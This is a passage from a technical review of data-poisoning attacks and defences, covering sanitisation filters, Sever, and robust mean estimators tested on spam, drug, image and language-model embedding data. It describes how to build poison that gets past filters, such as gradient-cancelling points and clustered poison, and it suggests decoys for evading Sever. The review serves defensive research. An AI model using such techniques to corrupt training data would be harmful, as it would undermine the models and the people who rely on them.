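Clustering does not get poison past the distance and slab filters when the ratio is low, because 3% of the data can't move the class centres far. Against these filters, the attacker instead searches for the most harmful points within the permitted region. He can also cluster the poison there without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for the usual two-class linear models and a fixed filter of this type, if poison scattered throughout the permitted region can produce a given model, the same amount placed at just two locations, one for each class, can produce it too. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, since near-duplicates work almost as well.

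A more accurate detector may not solve the problem, because even one based on the exact distribution of genuine values would have to accept plausible values that all pull the model in the same direction. Koh and colleagues considered algorithms with proofs of robustness, such as Sever, more promising. They did not attack Sever themselves, though its developers tested it on Enron.

### When the attacker misjudges the training procedure

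Koh and colleagues also tested attackers with wrong information about how the defender trains. They prepared the attacks on Enron for a regularisation strength of 0.09, then varied the defender's value from 0.009 to 0.9. At the lowest value, with the distance filter in place, error stayed below 10% under the influence attack but still reached 22% under the min-max attack.

In two other tests, the defender either stopped training after a single pass through the data or used a different loss function. All the attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter now reduced the damage significantly. The attacker had chosen points that would have a low loss under the model he expected, and under a somewhat different model some of them had a loss high enough for the filter to catch. An attacker who anticipated this could choose points with a lower loss to begin with, but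 the attack would then do somewhat less damage.

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which limits how far any one point can move the model, made the attacks more harmful against the distance filter. They explain that a tightly constrained model cannot fit both the poison and the genuine emails, so it fits the genuine ones less well. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) is more favourable to regularisation, even though its attacker knows everything about the victim. The findings probably differ because of how the strength was chosen. Koh and colleagues varied it without changing the attack, while the defender in the 2020 paper chooses it using a small clean dataset. Carnerero Cano (2023), in *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, also reports a benefit when the defender tunes regularisation on trusted data. Regularisation tuned on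 clean data may help, but a defender with only poisoned data has no reliable way to find the right setting.

### Stealthy attacks on regression

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues at Imperial College London assume a stealthy attacker who knows the training data, the features and the model but not the defence. The attacker therefore uses the same poisoned data against every defence.

The researchers argue that the attacker has reason to be cautious, since a defender who notices the attack may throw away the whole training set. Hidden points each do less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. They argue that poison shares as high as 45% are realistic for sensor data. Many sensors come from the same few suppliers and have the same weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many more with little extra effort.

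Even when the attacker cared only about damage, some defences helped only at poison shares below about 15% and made the model worse above that. The researchers also attacked small neural networks trained on the loan and heart-disease data, and most of the defences again failed against hidden poison. On the loan data, the defences generally did worse with neural networks than with linear regression.

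The results use a measure called test defence gain:

gain = (undefended error − defended error) / undefended error.

A negative gain means that the defence increased the error. Unlike damage undone, gain is calculated without the clean error, which matters when an attack does little harm. If hidden poison raises the error from 1.00 to 1.10, a perfect defence has a gain of only 9%, while a defence that discards too many genuine points and raises the error to 1.65 has a gain of −50%. On the graphs for the stealthiest attacks, gains can therefore fall much further below zero than they can rise above it.

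Most of the tested defences removed a fixed 40% of the data, and BayesClean, the researchers' own defence, may remove more. With its published settings, it rejects or flags every point more than half a predicted standard deviation from the model's prediction, and the researchers also rejected the flagged points in their experiments. If the rule works as described and the clean points' errors are normally distributed with that standard deviation, BayesClean discards about 62% of the clean data. Its advantage over other defences at high poison shares may partly come from removing more points.

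Defences that rank points by their error have a more basic limit, which Carnerero Cano's thesis calls "poisonability". This is the number of poisoned points at which clean and poisoned points have the same average error. Above that number, these defences tend to rank clean points as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

A simple example shows how few points this can take. Suppose that 100 clean points all have a feature value of 1 and a response of 0, and that the defender fits a line through the origin by least squares. The attacker adds 25 points with a feature value of 4 and a response of 1. The fitted slope is

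(25 × 4 × 1) / (100 × 1² + 25 × 4²) = 0.2.

The line predicts 0.2 at the clean points, where the response is 0, and 0.8 at the poisoned points, where the response is 1. Every point has an error of 0.2, although only a fifth of the data is poisoned. With a 26th poisoned point, the clean points would have the larger errors, and TRIM would begin by discarding them. If the poisoned points had a feature value of 1 like the clean points, the attacker would need 100 of them to make the errors equal.

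### How much knowledge to give the attacker

Few real attackers would know as much as the one in the 2018 experiments, but how unrealistic that attacker is depends on the application. Film reviews are public, and the person who posts one usually supplies the star rating, so an outsider may control both the text and the label. The attacks on Enron require the same control, but a company's email is private and the recipient normally decides what counts as spam. They also produce lists of word counts that might not correspond to any coherent text. A person reading the emails would notice this, but Koh and colleagues are concerned with datasets too large for anyone to read.

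The attacker's knowledge of the test set may inflate the results. The KKT attack on Enron chose from 48 candidate models and seven ways of dividing the poison between the classes, using the combination that gave the highest error on the 1,035 test emails. The candidate models were themselves trained on mislabelled copies of test emails. The reported 22.5% error was measured on those same emails, and the error on new emails could well be lower.

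The usual argument for assuming a worst-case attacker is that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that a determined attacker can often work out the details of a system. Substitute data may also be good enough for an attacker. In the 2018 experiments with TRIM, an attack on house prices prepared without access to the real training set did more damage than one prepared with it. The mismatched attacks on Enron and the stealthy attacks on regression don't settle whether substitute data is good enough, because in both the attacker still saw the clean training data.

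The 2018 results refute the claim that these filters make it safe to train on data from anyone, but they do not show how much damage a typical attacker would do. The filters did limit the older, simpler attacks, so a filter that takes little compute may still be worth using for a company that expects only crude spam campaigns.

Testing filters only against weaker attacks can make them look far safer than they are. On the handwritten digits, at a poison ratio of 30%, the influence attack raised the error by only 7.5 percentage points, while the specialised attack from 2017 had raised it by 39.

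## Sever on drug-activity and spam data

Sever ranks training points by their gradients, which measure how strongly and in what direction each point pulls on the model, whereas the filters that failed on Enron rank points by their features or their loss. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) present the method as an addition to ordinary training and test it on a drug-discovery dataset and the same Enron emails. Sever's proof and its strong results concern different versions of the algorithm.

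### How Sever ranks points

1. Train the model in the usual way on all the remaining points.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the trained model.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each of them.
4. Find the direction in which the centred gradients vary most.
5. Score each point by the square of its centred gradient's component along that direction.
6. Remove the points with the highest scores and go back to step 1.

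In least squares, a point with features x and response y has the gradient

x(w · x − y),

where w is the list of coefficients. This is the point's features multiplied by its residual, so the score takes account of both, whereas a loss filter uses only the residual and a distance filter only the features. Sever can therefore separate points that TRIM cannot. In the earlier example of 100 clean points with a feature value of 1 and 25 poisoned points with a feature value of 4, every point had an error of 0.2. The gradients are 0.2 for the clean points and −0.8 for the poisoned ones, which gives scores of 0.04 and 0.64, so Sever would remove the poison first.

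The poisoned points have larger gradients here because a small group can keep the model away from the clean solution only if its average gradient is much larger than that of the clean points. Ignoring any regularisation penalty, training stops where all the gradients add up to zero. If the clean gradients average g, the poisoned ones must therefore average −g/α, where α is the poison ratio. At a ratio of 5%, that is 20 times as large.

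Sever scores gradients along one direction instead of by their length, for the same reason that spectral filtering scores features this way. When the model has many parameters, poisoned gradients of ordinary length can still stand out along a direction they share.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%, Sever returns a model whose true average gradient is at most of order σ√ε, plus an allowance for imprecise training. Here ε is the share of points that the attacker controls, and σ² must bound the variance of the clean gradients in every direction for every candidate model. When the loss is convex, a small average gradient also means that the loss is close to its minimum.

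A simplified version of the argument shows where σ√ε comes from. If the clean gradients at the final model have an average of length g, the poisoned ones have an average about g/ε long. The poisoned points make up a share ε of the data, so they add at least about ε × (g/ε)² = g²/ε to the variance in that direction. Sever stops only when the variance in every direction is below some multiple C of σ². Therefore

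g²/ε ≤ Cσ², or g ≤ √C · σ√ε.

The number of parameters does not appear because the argument looks at only one direction at a time.

In the version with the proof, Sever draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score and removes every point above it, so a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. If the variance is above the limit, clean points cannot account for most of it, so each round removes, on average, at least as many poisoned points as clean ones.

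The proof does not cover the experiments. It allows for the removal of up to 11ε of the data and needs two thirds of the data to remain, so as written it works only for ε up to about 3%. It also needs very large samples so that the clean gradients behave well. For linear regression with d features, the stated sample size is of order d⁵/ε². With the drug data's 410 features and ε = 10%, that is about 10¹⁵ points, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The training set has 3,084. For a support vector machine on Enron with ε = 1%, the corresponding figure is about 6.7 million emails, compared with 4,137. The guarantee for that classifier also allows extra hinge loss of order ε^¼, which is 0.32 at ε = 1%, again before a constant. In the slides for their conference talk, Diakonikolas and colleagues call the sample sizes and running times "not super tight".

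Real data might meet the condition on the gradients without such large samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that their datasets appeared to meet it, but add that clean data often vary strongly in a few directions. On such data, the direction Sever finds may separate two genuine groups, and the filter would then delete members of the smaller one. The researchers expect Sever to work best with many roughly independent features that all help to predict the answer.

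### The version in the experiments

For their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the random cut-off and the stopping rule with a simpler procedure that removes a fixed fraction of the points in each of a fixed number of rounds. This procedure does not need a value for σ, but the researchers based the fraction on the true amount of poison, an advantage that TRIM also had in 2018.

They poisoned the data at ratios from 0.5% to 10%. In the theory the attacker may replace clean points, but in the experiments he could only add new ones. The six baselines were:

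- no defence
- removing points whose features lie far from the mean
- removing points with a large loss
- removing points with a long gradient
- removing points whose gradient lies far from the average gradient
- RANSAC

The four baseline filters removed as many points as Sever and also refitted the model after each round, so their comparison with Sever depends only on how each method ranks the points. For RANSAC, the researchers reported the lowest test error among all the models it fitted, which gave it an advantage because a real user could not have known which model that was. They chose the regularisation strength on the uncorrupted data and kept it fixed for every method.

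### An attack on the drug data

The drug dataset, taken from the drug-discovery database ChEMBL, has 4,084 records with 410 features each. The task is to predict the activity level of a protein. Diakonikolas and colleagues used 3,084 records for training and 1,000 for testing. They centred the features with a robust estimate of the mean, because poisoned records would have shifted an ordinary mean, and then fitted the model with ridge regression.

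They designed an attack that makes the model useless by driving all its coefficients to zero, so that it predicts the same activity for every record. If X and y are the clean features and responses and p is the number of poisoned points, every poisoned point has

features Xᵀy/(a·p) and response −b,

plus a little random noise in the features. When all coefficients are zero, the clean gradients add up to −Xᵀy. If a = b, the poisoned gradients add up to exactly Xᵀy, so the total is zero and training stops there.

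The settings a and b let the attacker hide from different filters. A small b gives the poisoned points a small loss, and a large a keeps their features close to the mean. When a = b, the attacker cannot do both, because each poisoned point's features multiplied by its response must equal −Xᵀy/p. Only adding more poisoned points shrinks this product, which probably explains why the attack needed a ratio of at least about 5% on the drug data. Changing a and b together does not hide the poison from Sever, since the gradient at zero coefficients depends on the same product.

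The researchers tuned a and b once to defeat the baselines and once to cause the largest error for Sever. For each defence and poison ratio, they ran three tests with fresh poison and reported the median. The table shows the reported errors for a ratio of 10%, at which poison makes up 9.1% of all the data.

| | Mean squared error | Increase over clean baseline | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
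| Clean baseline | 1.23 | – | 1.11 |
| Sever | 1.42 | 15% | 1.19 |
| Best of the other methods | 1.51 | 23% | 1.23 |
| Worst of the other methods | 2.33 | 89% | 1.53 |

Sever did best, but the next-best method was close behind. Sever had no substantial advantage on this dataset below a ratio of about 5.5%.

Diakonikolas and colleagues show the error without a defence only in their graphs, so it is uncertain how much of the damage Sever undid. Their six baselines included using no defence, so if the quoted range covers all six, the undefended error was between 1.51 and 2.33. Sever would then have undone between 32% and 83% of the damage. Most of the other methods did worse than no defence, which suggests that the undefended error was towards the lower end of its range and the share undone was nearer 32%.

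Sever's error stayed relatively small when the researchers tuned the attack against it. But they changed only the two settings, and the attack still placed all the poison around one point, where the poisoned points' gradients share a direction and are easiest for Sever to find. An attacker who designed the poison with Sever in mind might do better, for example by adding a few decoys with enormous gradients in a harmless direction, so that Sever uses the early rounds of its fixed schedule to remove genuine points along that direction.

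### Why most of the baselines did worse than no defence

At a poison ratio of 10%, the schedule removed 5% of the points in each of four rounds. This came to roughly 630 points in total, about twice the number of poisoned points (308). If a filter removed only clean points, about 2,450 clean points would remain and the poison ratio would rise to about 12.5%.

Which clean points the loss filter removes also matters. Once the attack has driven the coefficients close to zero, the model predicts the average activity for every record, so the records with the largest losses are those with unusually high or low activity. These records are the most informative about how activity depends on the features, so deleting them weakens the evidence against the poisoned model and leaves the poison in place.

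RONI and Huber's loss also did worse than no defence in the 2018 tests on house prices. A user who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect therefore cannot assume that some filtering is better than none.

### Natural outliers in the drug data

At low poison ratios, all the defences gave a lower error on the drug data than the clean baseline. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to a few natural outliers in the data. At a ratio of 1%, only 31 points are poisoned but the schedule removes about 62, so at least 31 of those removed are genuine, and removing some of them improved the predictions.

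A defence could therefore achieve a lower error than the clean baseline of 1.23. Part of each filter's apparent success against poison may come from removing faults unrelated to the attack. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could apply the same trimming to the unpoisoned data and use the result as a second baseline. If that gave an error of 1.15, for example, Sever's 1.42 would be 0.27 above the second baseline, compared with 0.19 above the first.

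A lower average error does not show that the deleted records were mistakes. Some may describe unusual compounds, which could matter most to a chemist looking for exceptional activity.

### Spam at 1% and 3% poison

Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the Enron spam data and generated attacks by varying the settings of the method in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They mention 96 settings in one place and 48 attacks in another. Sever and the other filters scored and removed emails separately in each class, in two rounds.

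The schedule allowed for an attacker who put all the poison in the smaller class. About 30% of the clean emails are spam, so at a poison ratio of 3% the filters removed about 10% of each class. That came to about 414 emails, although the data contained only 124 poisoned ones. The filters in the earlier Enron tests removed about 213.

At a poisoning ratio of 1%, Sever's error under the worst attack was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the baselines and 3% on clean data. On the 1,035 test emails, Sever made 76 mistakes, the baselines 139 to 212, and the model trained on clean data about 30. If the baselines again include an undefended model, Sever removed between 58% and 75% of the error the attack added.

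These figures show each method's result under the attack that hurt it most. That is the right comparison for an attacker who knows the defence, but it exaggerates Sever's advantage against one who does not, because no single attack defeated all the baselines. Some baselines did well against particular attacks, but only Sever was consistently accurate.

At a ratio of 3%, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%, or 140 emails, though the baselines still did worse. Its error was at most 7% in 42 of 48 attacks and much higher in the other six. The researchers traced these failures to poisoned emails that the filter could not detect in the early rounds. With the hinge loss, an email that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin has a gradient of zero. If the poison has moved the model far enough to fit some of the poisoned emails this well, those emails no longer influence it and get low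 scores. When Sever removes other poisoned emails, the model moves back and misclassifies the undetected ones, which then get high scores. After two rounds, some of them were still in the data.

A third round brought the error down to at most 7.4% in all six cases. The researchers removed fewer emails per round to compensate, so the improvement came from refitting more often and not from deleting more data. This is good evidence for their explanation, but weaker evidence about how Sever would perform in use, because they added the round after seeing which attacks had succeeded and give three-round results only for those six. They also say that any method needs a third round against these attacks, but report no three-round errors for the baselines. An attacker who knew that Sever would stop after three rounds might hide some of the poison until a fourth.

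Diakonikolas and colleagues also tested a support vector machine on simulated data with 500 features, using 56 attacks at each poison ratio. Under the attacks that most damaged the loss filter, the filter's error exceeded 30% at a ratio of 1.5%, while Sever's stayed close to the clean error of 5.8%. Sever's worst error across ratios of up to 3% was 9.05%.

### What the score histograms add

The researchers do not report trimming precision or recall, but their histograms of the scores that different methods assign to clean and poisoned points give some idea of how accurately each method trims.

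On the drug data with 10% poison, the distance filter gave the poisoned points scores well inside the clean range. The loss filter did the same on simulated data. In both cases, any cut-off that removed the poison would also have removed many clean points. Sever's scores for the poisoned drug records lay clearly in the upper tail, where a cut-off could remove them while losing few clean records.

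The schedule makes Sever's precision lower than this separation suggests. Sever removed about twice as many points as the attacker had added, so even if it had caught all the poison, about half of the removed records would have been genuine. The histograms don't show how much of Sever's remaining error came from poison it missed and how much from genuine records it deleted.

The researchers chose the histograms as examples, and those for the drug and simulated data show only the scores after the first fit. On Enron, three successive histograms show why the first fit can mislead. Many poisoned emails start with a score of zero, but by the third round almost all the remaining poisoned emails have large scores. The Enron graphs enlarge the bars for poisoned emails tenfold to make them visible, so the relative heights of the bars are a poor guide to precision.

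### Later tests on handwritten digits

Two later papers tested Sever on the full ten-digit MNIST dataset against attacks they introduced. Gautam Kamath, one of Sever's developers, co-wrote both, so the tests are not fully independent.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the attacker trains a separate network to generate poisoned images that keep their original labels. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes Gradient Canceling, an attack that works on the same principle as the one on the drug data. The attacker chooses a badly damaged model, then searches for poisoned images whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at that model, so that training does not move away from it. These images may contain pixel values outside the normal range, which a simple check could detect, so the researchers also tested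 a version that clips the values to the range of the clean images.

The table shows results at a 3% poison ratio. Losses are in percentage points of test accuracy, and damage undone is calculated from them.

| Attack | Model | Accuracy lost, no defence | Accuracy lost, Sever | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images (2022) | Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.13 | 24% |
| | Simple neural network | 1.50 | 1.32 | 12% |
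| | Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.98 | 12% |
| Gradient Canceling (2023) | Logistic regression | 22.79 | 12.81 | 44% |
| | Simple neural network | 6.10 | 3.22 | 47% |
| | Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.55 | 42% |
| Gradient Canceling, clipped | Logistic regression | 11.28 | 9.66 | 14% |
| | Simple neural network | 3.25 | 2.26 | 30% |
| | Convolutional network | 5.87 | 4.36 | 26% |

Sever still did better than two other defences in all nine cases. One was a filter based on influence functions, which estimate how much each point affects the trained model. The other was MaxUp, which trains on the worst of several random alterations of each image. Neither undid more than about 12% of the damage in any case, and MaxUp usually undid almost none.

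Sever always undid less than half of the damage. Both papers call its effect on the attacks significant. That is fair for the unclipped version of Gradient Canceling, but it overstates the result for the 2022 attack on the convolutional network, where Sever helped the network classify only 13 more of 10,000 test images correctly.

The weaker results may be partly due to how these experiments used Sever. The papers describe a filter that removed only as many points as the attacker had added, and they don't mention repeated rounds. The original experiments removed at least twice as many over several rounds, and on Enron the number of rounds made a large difference. With the smaller limit, Sever could have removed all the poison only by ranking every poisoned point above every clean one, and the results imply that it missed much of the harmful poison.

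Sever also became less effective as the poison increased. Against unclipped Gradient Canceling at a ratio of 10%, it undid 6% of the damage for logistic regression, 22% for the simple network and 18% for the convolutional one. To balance the clean gradients, the average poisoned gradient has to be about 33 times as large as the average clean one at a ratio of 3%, but only 10 times as large at 10%, so the poison should stand out less at the higher ratio.

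Neither attack was designed to evade Sever. The 2022 paper suggests that an attacker might do so by limiting how far the poisoned gradients spread along their main direction, but it does not test this.

*GradSentry* (2026), a more recent gradient-based method, filters examples used to fine-tune language models. It computes the gradient of the model's output layer for each example and measures how evenly that gradient is spread over its 16 strongest directions. Sever instead looks for one direction that many points share, so results for GradSentry cannot confirm or refute Sever's.

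## Robust mean estimators on neural-network embeddings

Sever filters gradients because each step of gradient descent follows their average. Many other learning methods also depend on an average. The sphere and slab filters start from the average of each class, and federated learning averages the updates its participants send. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) lists classification, regression and stochastic optimisation among the tasks that use a robust mean as a component.

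An embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a word or an image, usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, while a user may have only a few hundred examples to average. The data therefore often have more dimensions than points. Anderson and Phillips compared mean estimators under these conditions, first on simulated data and then on embeddings.

### The estimators

Error here means the straight-line distance between the estimated mean and the true mean. Several estimators take the expected share of poisoned points, τ, as an input. In nearly all the tests with poison, Anderson and Phillips set τ to the true share, ε (η in their notation).

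| Estimator | How it works |
|---|---|
| Sample mean | Averages all the points |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the median of each coordinate separately |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | Cuts a share τ from each end of each coordinate and averages the rest |
| Median of means | Splits the points into ten groups, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of the ten averages |
| Geometric median | Finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points |
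| Simplified Lee–Valiant | Makes a rough estimate from half of the points, then averages the other half without those farthest from the estimate |
| LRV (Lai, Rao and Vempala) | Gives distant points less weight and works through the directions of the data in stages |
| Projected gradient descent | Gives each point a weight and adjusts the weights step by step to make the largest variance in any direction as small as possible |

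The two remaining methods are filters that work in rounds. **Eigenvalue filtering** is the spectral filtering described in the first section. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) developed it for practical use. It measures how far each point lies from the median in the direction of greatest variance, then removes the tail that has more points than a normal distribution would have there.

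Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, introduced **quantum entropy scoring**, which looks at all directions at once. If m is the sample mean and Σ the covariance matrix, a point x gets the score

(x − m)ᵀ U (x − m), where U = exp(αΣ) / tr(exp(αΣ)).

The matrix U gives more weight to directions in which the data vary more. At α = 0 all directions count equally, so the score depends only on the point's distance from the mean. At a very large α only the direction of greatest variance counts, as in eigenvalue filtering. Anderson and Phillips used α = 4 and removed a fraction τ/2 of the points in each round. Because the score covers many directions, one round can remove several clusters that eigenvalue filtering would have to remove one at a time.

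### A cluster at an ordinary distance

The main simulated test combines normally distributed genuine points with the tight cluster of poisoned points from the first section. In d dimensions, both groups lie about √d from the mean, so no poisoned point is unusually far out. But the poisoned points all lie in the same direction, so if they make up a fraction ε of the data, they shift the mean by ε√d. With 500 dimensions and 10% poison, the shift is 0.1 × 22.4 = 2.24. The measured error of the sample mean with 500 points was 2.47, because sampling error in the genuine points adds to the shift.

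Trimming each coordinate separately does not help much. A point can be √d from the centre while being only one standard deviation too high in each coordinate, so each of its values looks ordinary. Suppose 100 of a coordinate's 1,000 values are poisoned in this way. Cutting 100 values from each end removes 100 genuine values at the bottom, but about 84 genuine and 16 poisoned ones at the top. Because most of the poison remains and the cut removes more low genuine values than high ones, the average ends up about 0.12 too high, compared with 0.10 without trimming.

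*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that coordinate-wise estimators miss poison placed in directions not aligned with the axes. In the simulated tests, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median did far worse than the best estimators and, at high poison shares, worse than the sample mean. A version of the trimmed mean for many dimensions has the best possible error rate, but according to Oliveira and colleagues, nobody knows how to compute it in a reasonable time.

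### The missing term in the threshold

In their original form, both filters keep removing points until the variance in every direction is below the threshold given in the first section, 1.69 for τ = 10%. Clean data meet it only when there are many more points than dimensions. With few points, some directions look more spread out by chance, and the filter always picks the most extreme one. For n clean points in d dimensions, the largest measured variance is about

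(1 + √(d/n))².

With 500 points and 500 dimensions, the largest variance is 4, so clean data fail the test. Removing points makes the problem worse. The largest variance rises to about 5.8 with 250 points left and about 10.5 with 100 left, so the filter continues until hardly any points remain. In 500 dimensions, clean data would need about 5,500 points to pass the old threshold.

Anderson and Phillips replaced the filter's threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)², where t = 10 allows a margin for chance. For n = 500 points in d = 500 dimensions, the threshold is (1 + 1 + 0.45)², or about 6. The poisoned cluster raises the variance in its own direction to about 46, so the filter still detects it. Once the cluster is gone, the variance falls back to about 4 and the filter stops.

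The table shows errors averaged over five runs, with 500 dimensions and the default poison share of 10%. The last row gives the expected error from averaging only the genuine points, calculated as √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of genuine points.

| Estimator | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points | Seconds, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
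| Eigenvalue filtering, old threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Eigenvalue filtering, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, old threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.70 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82.4 |
| LRV | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| Genuine points only | 1.05 | 1.67 | – |

Quantum entropy scoring with the old threshold did about as badly as picking one data point at random, which would give an error of about 22.4. With the new threshold, it removed nearly all the error the poison had added.

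The higher threshold lets an attacker shift the mean slightly further. A cluster with 10% of the points could lie between six and seven units from the centre without triggering it, which would shift the mean by 0.6 to 0.7. Combined with the sampling error, that would raise the total error from about 1.05 to about 1.15. Anderson and Phillips did not test an attack designed around the new threshold.

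Median of means also came close to the ideal in this test. This is surprising because if every group contains 10% poison, all ten averages shift by about the same amount, and so does their median. The order of the data may explain the result. If the poisoned points were next to each other in the dataset, 10% poison would fill just one of the ten groups and barely change the median. This would also explain why three groups worked better than ten once the poison share exceeded about 15%, since with three groups, up to a third of the data could be poisoned without affecting a second group. A real attacker's points might not be next to each other.

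### What counts as the true mean of real data

The true mean embedding of a word is unknown, unlike the true mean in a simulation, which the experimenter chooses. Anderson and Phillips therefore used two substitutes.

On data without poison, the estimators were tested by leaving out one point at a time, estimating the mean from the others and measuring the distance to the missing point. The smallest 90% of these distances were averaged, in case some examples did not belong. This measure can reveal a very bad estimator but hardly distinguishes the rest, because most of the distance comes from the natural spread of the points. With normal data in 500 dimensions, a perfect estimate would be about 22.36 from a typical point, and an estimate with an error of 2.47 would be about 22.50 away. No estimator clearly beat the sample mean by this measure on any of the embeddings, but that is only weak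 evidence that none was better.

The experiments on poisoned data used the sample mean of all the available genuine embeddings as the true mean. Without poison, the sample mean therefore has zero error by definition, and any estimator that gives a different answer counts as wrong. This could be unfair if the embeddings have heavy tails. In a simulation with heavy-tailed data, quantum entropy scoring, eigenvalue filtering, projected gradient descent and LRV all came closer to the true mean than the average of the genuine points did.

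Computing the reference mean from the same points used in the test also makes errors look smaller. If 360 of 400 genuine embeddings remain in the sample, their mean differs from the mean of all 400 by only about a third as much as from the mean of a large independent collection. The comparison is more informative at high poison shares, where the shift caused by the poison is larger than this effect.

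### Words and images

The main experiment used the word "field". ChatGPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about fields of land and 400 about fields of study, and four language models turned each occurrence of the word into an embedding with between 384 and 768 dimensions. The land sentences were the genuine data and the study sentences the poison. The sample size stayed at 400 while the poison share rose from 0% to 45%.

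The prompt specified unique sentences, but the published list has many duplicates. "The field was a vibrant green after the rain" appears at least six times. Identical sentences have identical embeddings, so there were fewer than 400 independent examples.

A second experiment used 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, with cats as the genuine data and dogs as the poison. Four image models produced the embeddings, which had 512 to 2,048 dimensions. A third experiment used 100 pleasant and 100 unpleasant words with GloVe embeddings, which give each word a single fixed representation, in 50 to 300 dimensions. Anderson and Phillips report the errors on embeddings only as graphs. The table compares their description of these results with the simulated test. "Near-ideal" means almost as good as the average of the genuine points. Both filters use the new threshold.

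| Estimator | Simulated normal data | "Field" | Cats and dogs | GloVe words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy scoring | Near-ideal | Near-ideal | Near-ideal | Best at 200 and 300 dimensions, but not near-ideal |
| Eigenvalue filtering | Near-ideal | Very large errors | Very large errors | Same as sample mean |
| LRV | Near-ideal | Better than sample mean only at high poison shares | Mostly like sample mean, worse at low shares | Worse than sample mean at low shares, slightly better at high ones |
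| Median of means | Nearly as good, worse at high poison shares | Clearly better than sample mean | Better than sample mean | No consistent advantage |
| Simplified Lee–Valiant | Poor | Near-ideal except with one model | Slightly worse than sample mean at 10% poison | Better than sample mean, far from ideal |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | As poor as sample mean or worse | Slightly better than sample mean | Much worse than sample mean | Similar to sample mean or slightly worse |

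Only quantum entropy scoring stayed near the top throughout. Eigenvalue filtering and projected gradient descent were both near-ideal on normal data, but eigenvalue filtering did worse than no defence elsewhere, and projected gradient descent mostly did no better than the sample mean on images. More data did not restore the ranking from the simulations. With up to 5,000 photographs and 512 dimensions, only quantum entropy scoring and median of means consistently beat the sample mean, and the median-of-means result may again depend on the order of the points.

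The simple trimmed mean offered little protection in any of these tests and did real harm on the images. Anderson and Phillips suggest that the dogs were not obvious outliers among the cats. Skewed features may have contributed, since trimming equal shares from both ends of skewed data moves the average even when every value is genuine.

None of this poison was designed to do as much damage as possible. Dog embeddings shift the average of the cat embeddings by the poison share times the distance between the two averages, and nobody chose the dogs to maximise that shift. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how the estimators handle mislabelled examples than to how they would handle a deliberate attack.

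### Why the repaired filters still remove too much

The new threshold assumes that clean data vary equally in every direction. Anderson and Phillips rescaled the embeddings so that the average variance was 1, but embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. For 400 points and 768 dimensions, the threshold is about 8.3. If one direction holds 5% of the total variance, its variance after rescaling is 0.05 × 768, or about 38, even without any poison. The filter would treat that natural variation as an attack and keep removing points.

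Quantum entropy scoring avoided this on the embeddings only because Anderson and Phillips added a rule that stops it once it has removed more than a fraction 2τ of the points. Without the rule, its errors were much larger. The same rule barely helped eigenvalue filtering. When eigenvalue filtering removed a fixed share of points per round, as quantum entropy scoring does, it was at least as good as the sample mean on unpoisoned "field" embeddings from two language models, but it still did worse on poisoned ones except at high poison shares. This suggests that using many directions at once makes the scores more reliable on such data.

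The stopping rule makes τ more important. At τ = 10%, a filter that never gets below the threshold removes more than 80 of 400 points. If 40 of the 400 are poisoned, at least 40 of the removed points are genuine.

### A wrong guess at the poison share

Anderson and Phillips tested the effect of τ by varying it from 1% to 46% while keeping the true poison share at 20%. The results of eigenvalue filtering hardly changed, because with the new threshold, τ has only a small effect on which points are removed. Quantum entropy scoring without the stopping rule also did well throughout, since with a small τ it removes fewer points per round over more rounds.

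With the stopping rule, quantum entropy scoring did worse when τ was too low. At τ = 5% it stops after removing 10% to 12.5% of the data, so it leaves in poison amounting to at least 7.5% of the original points. Projected gradient descent also did worse when τ was too low, but neither method did worse when τ was too high. The trimmed mean and the simplified Lee–Valiant method remove a share of points set directly by τ, and in two of the four settings a higher τ made them worse than the sample mean.

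These tests used only simulated normal data, on which the threshold ends the filtering before the stopping rule applies. On embeddings, the stopping rule may determine how much data quantum entropy scoring removes, so the finding that a high guess is harmless may not hold.

Anderson and Phillips cite a 2022 proof that an estimator can achieve the best possible error rate without knowing what share of the data is poisoned. However, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) finds that not knowing this share makes it harder to establish how far off the estimate could be.

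### A test on steering vectors

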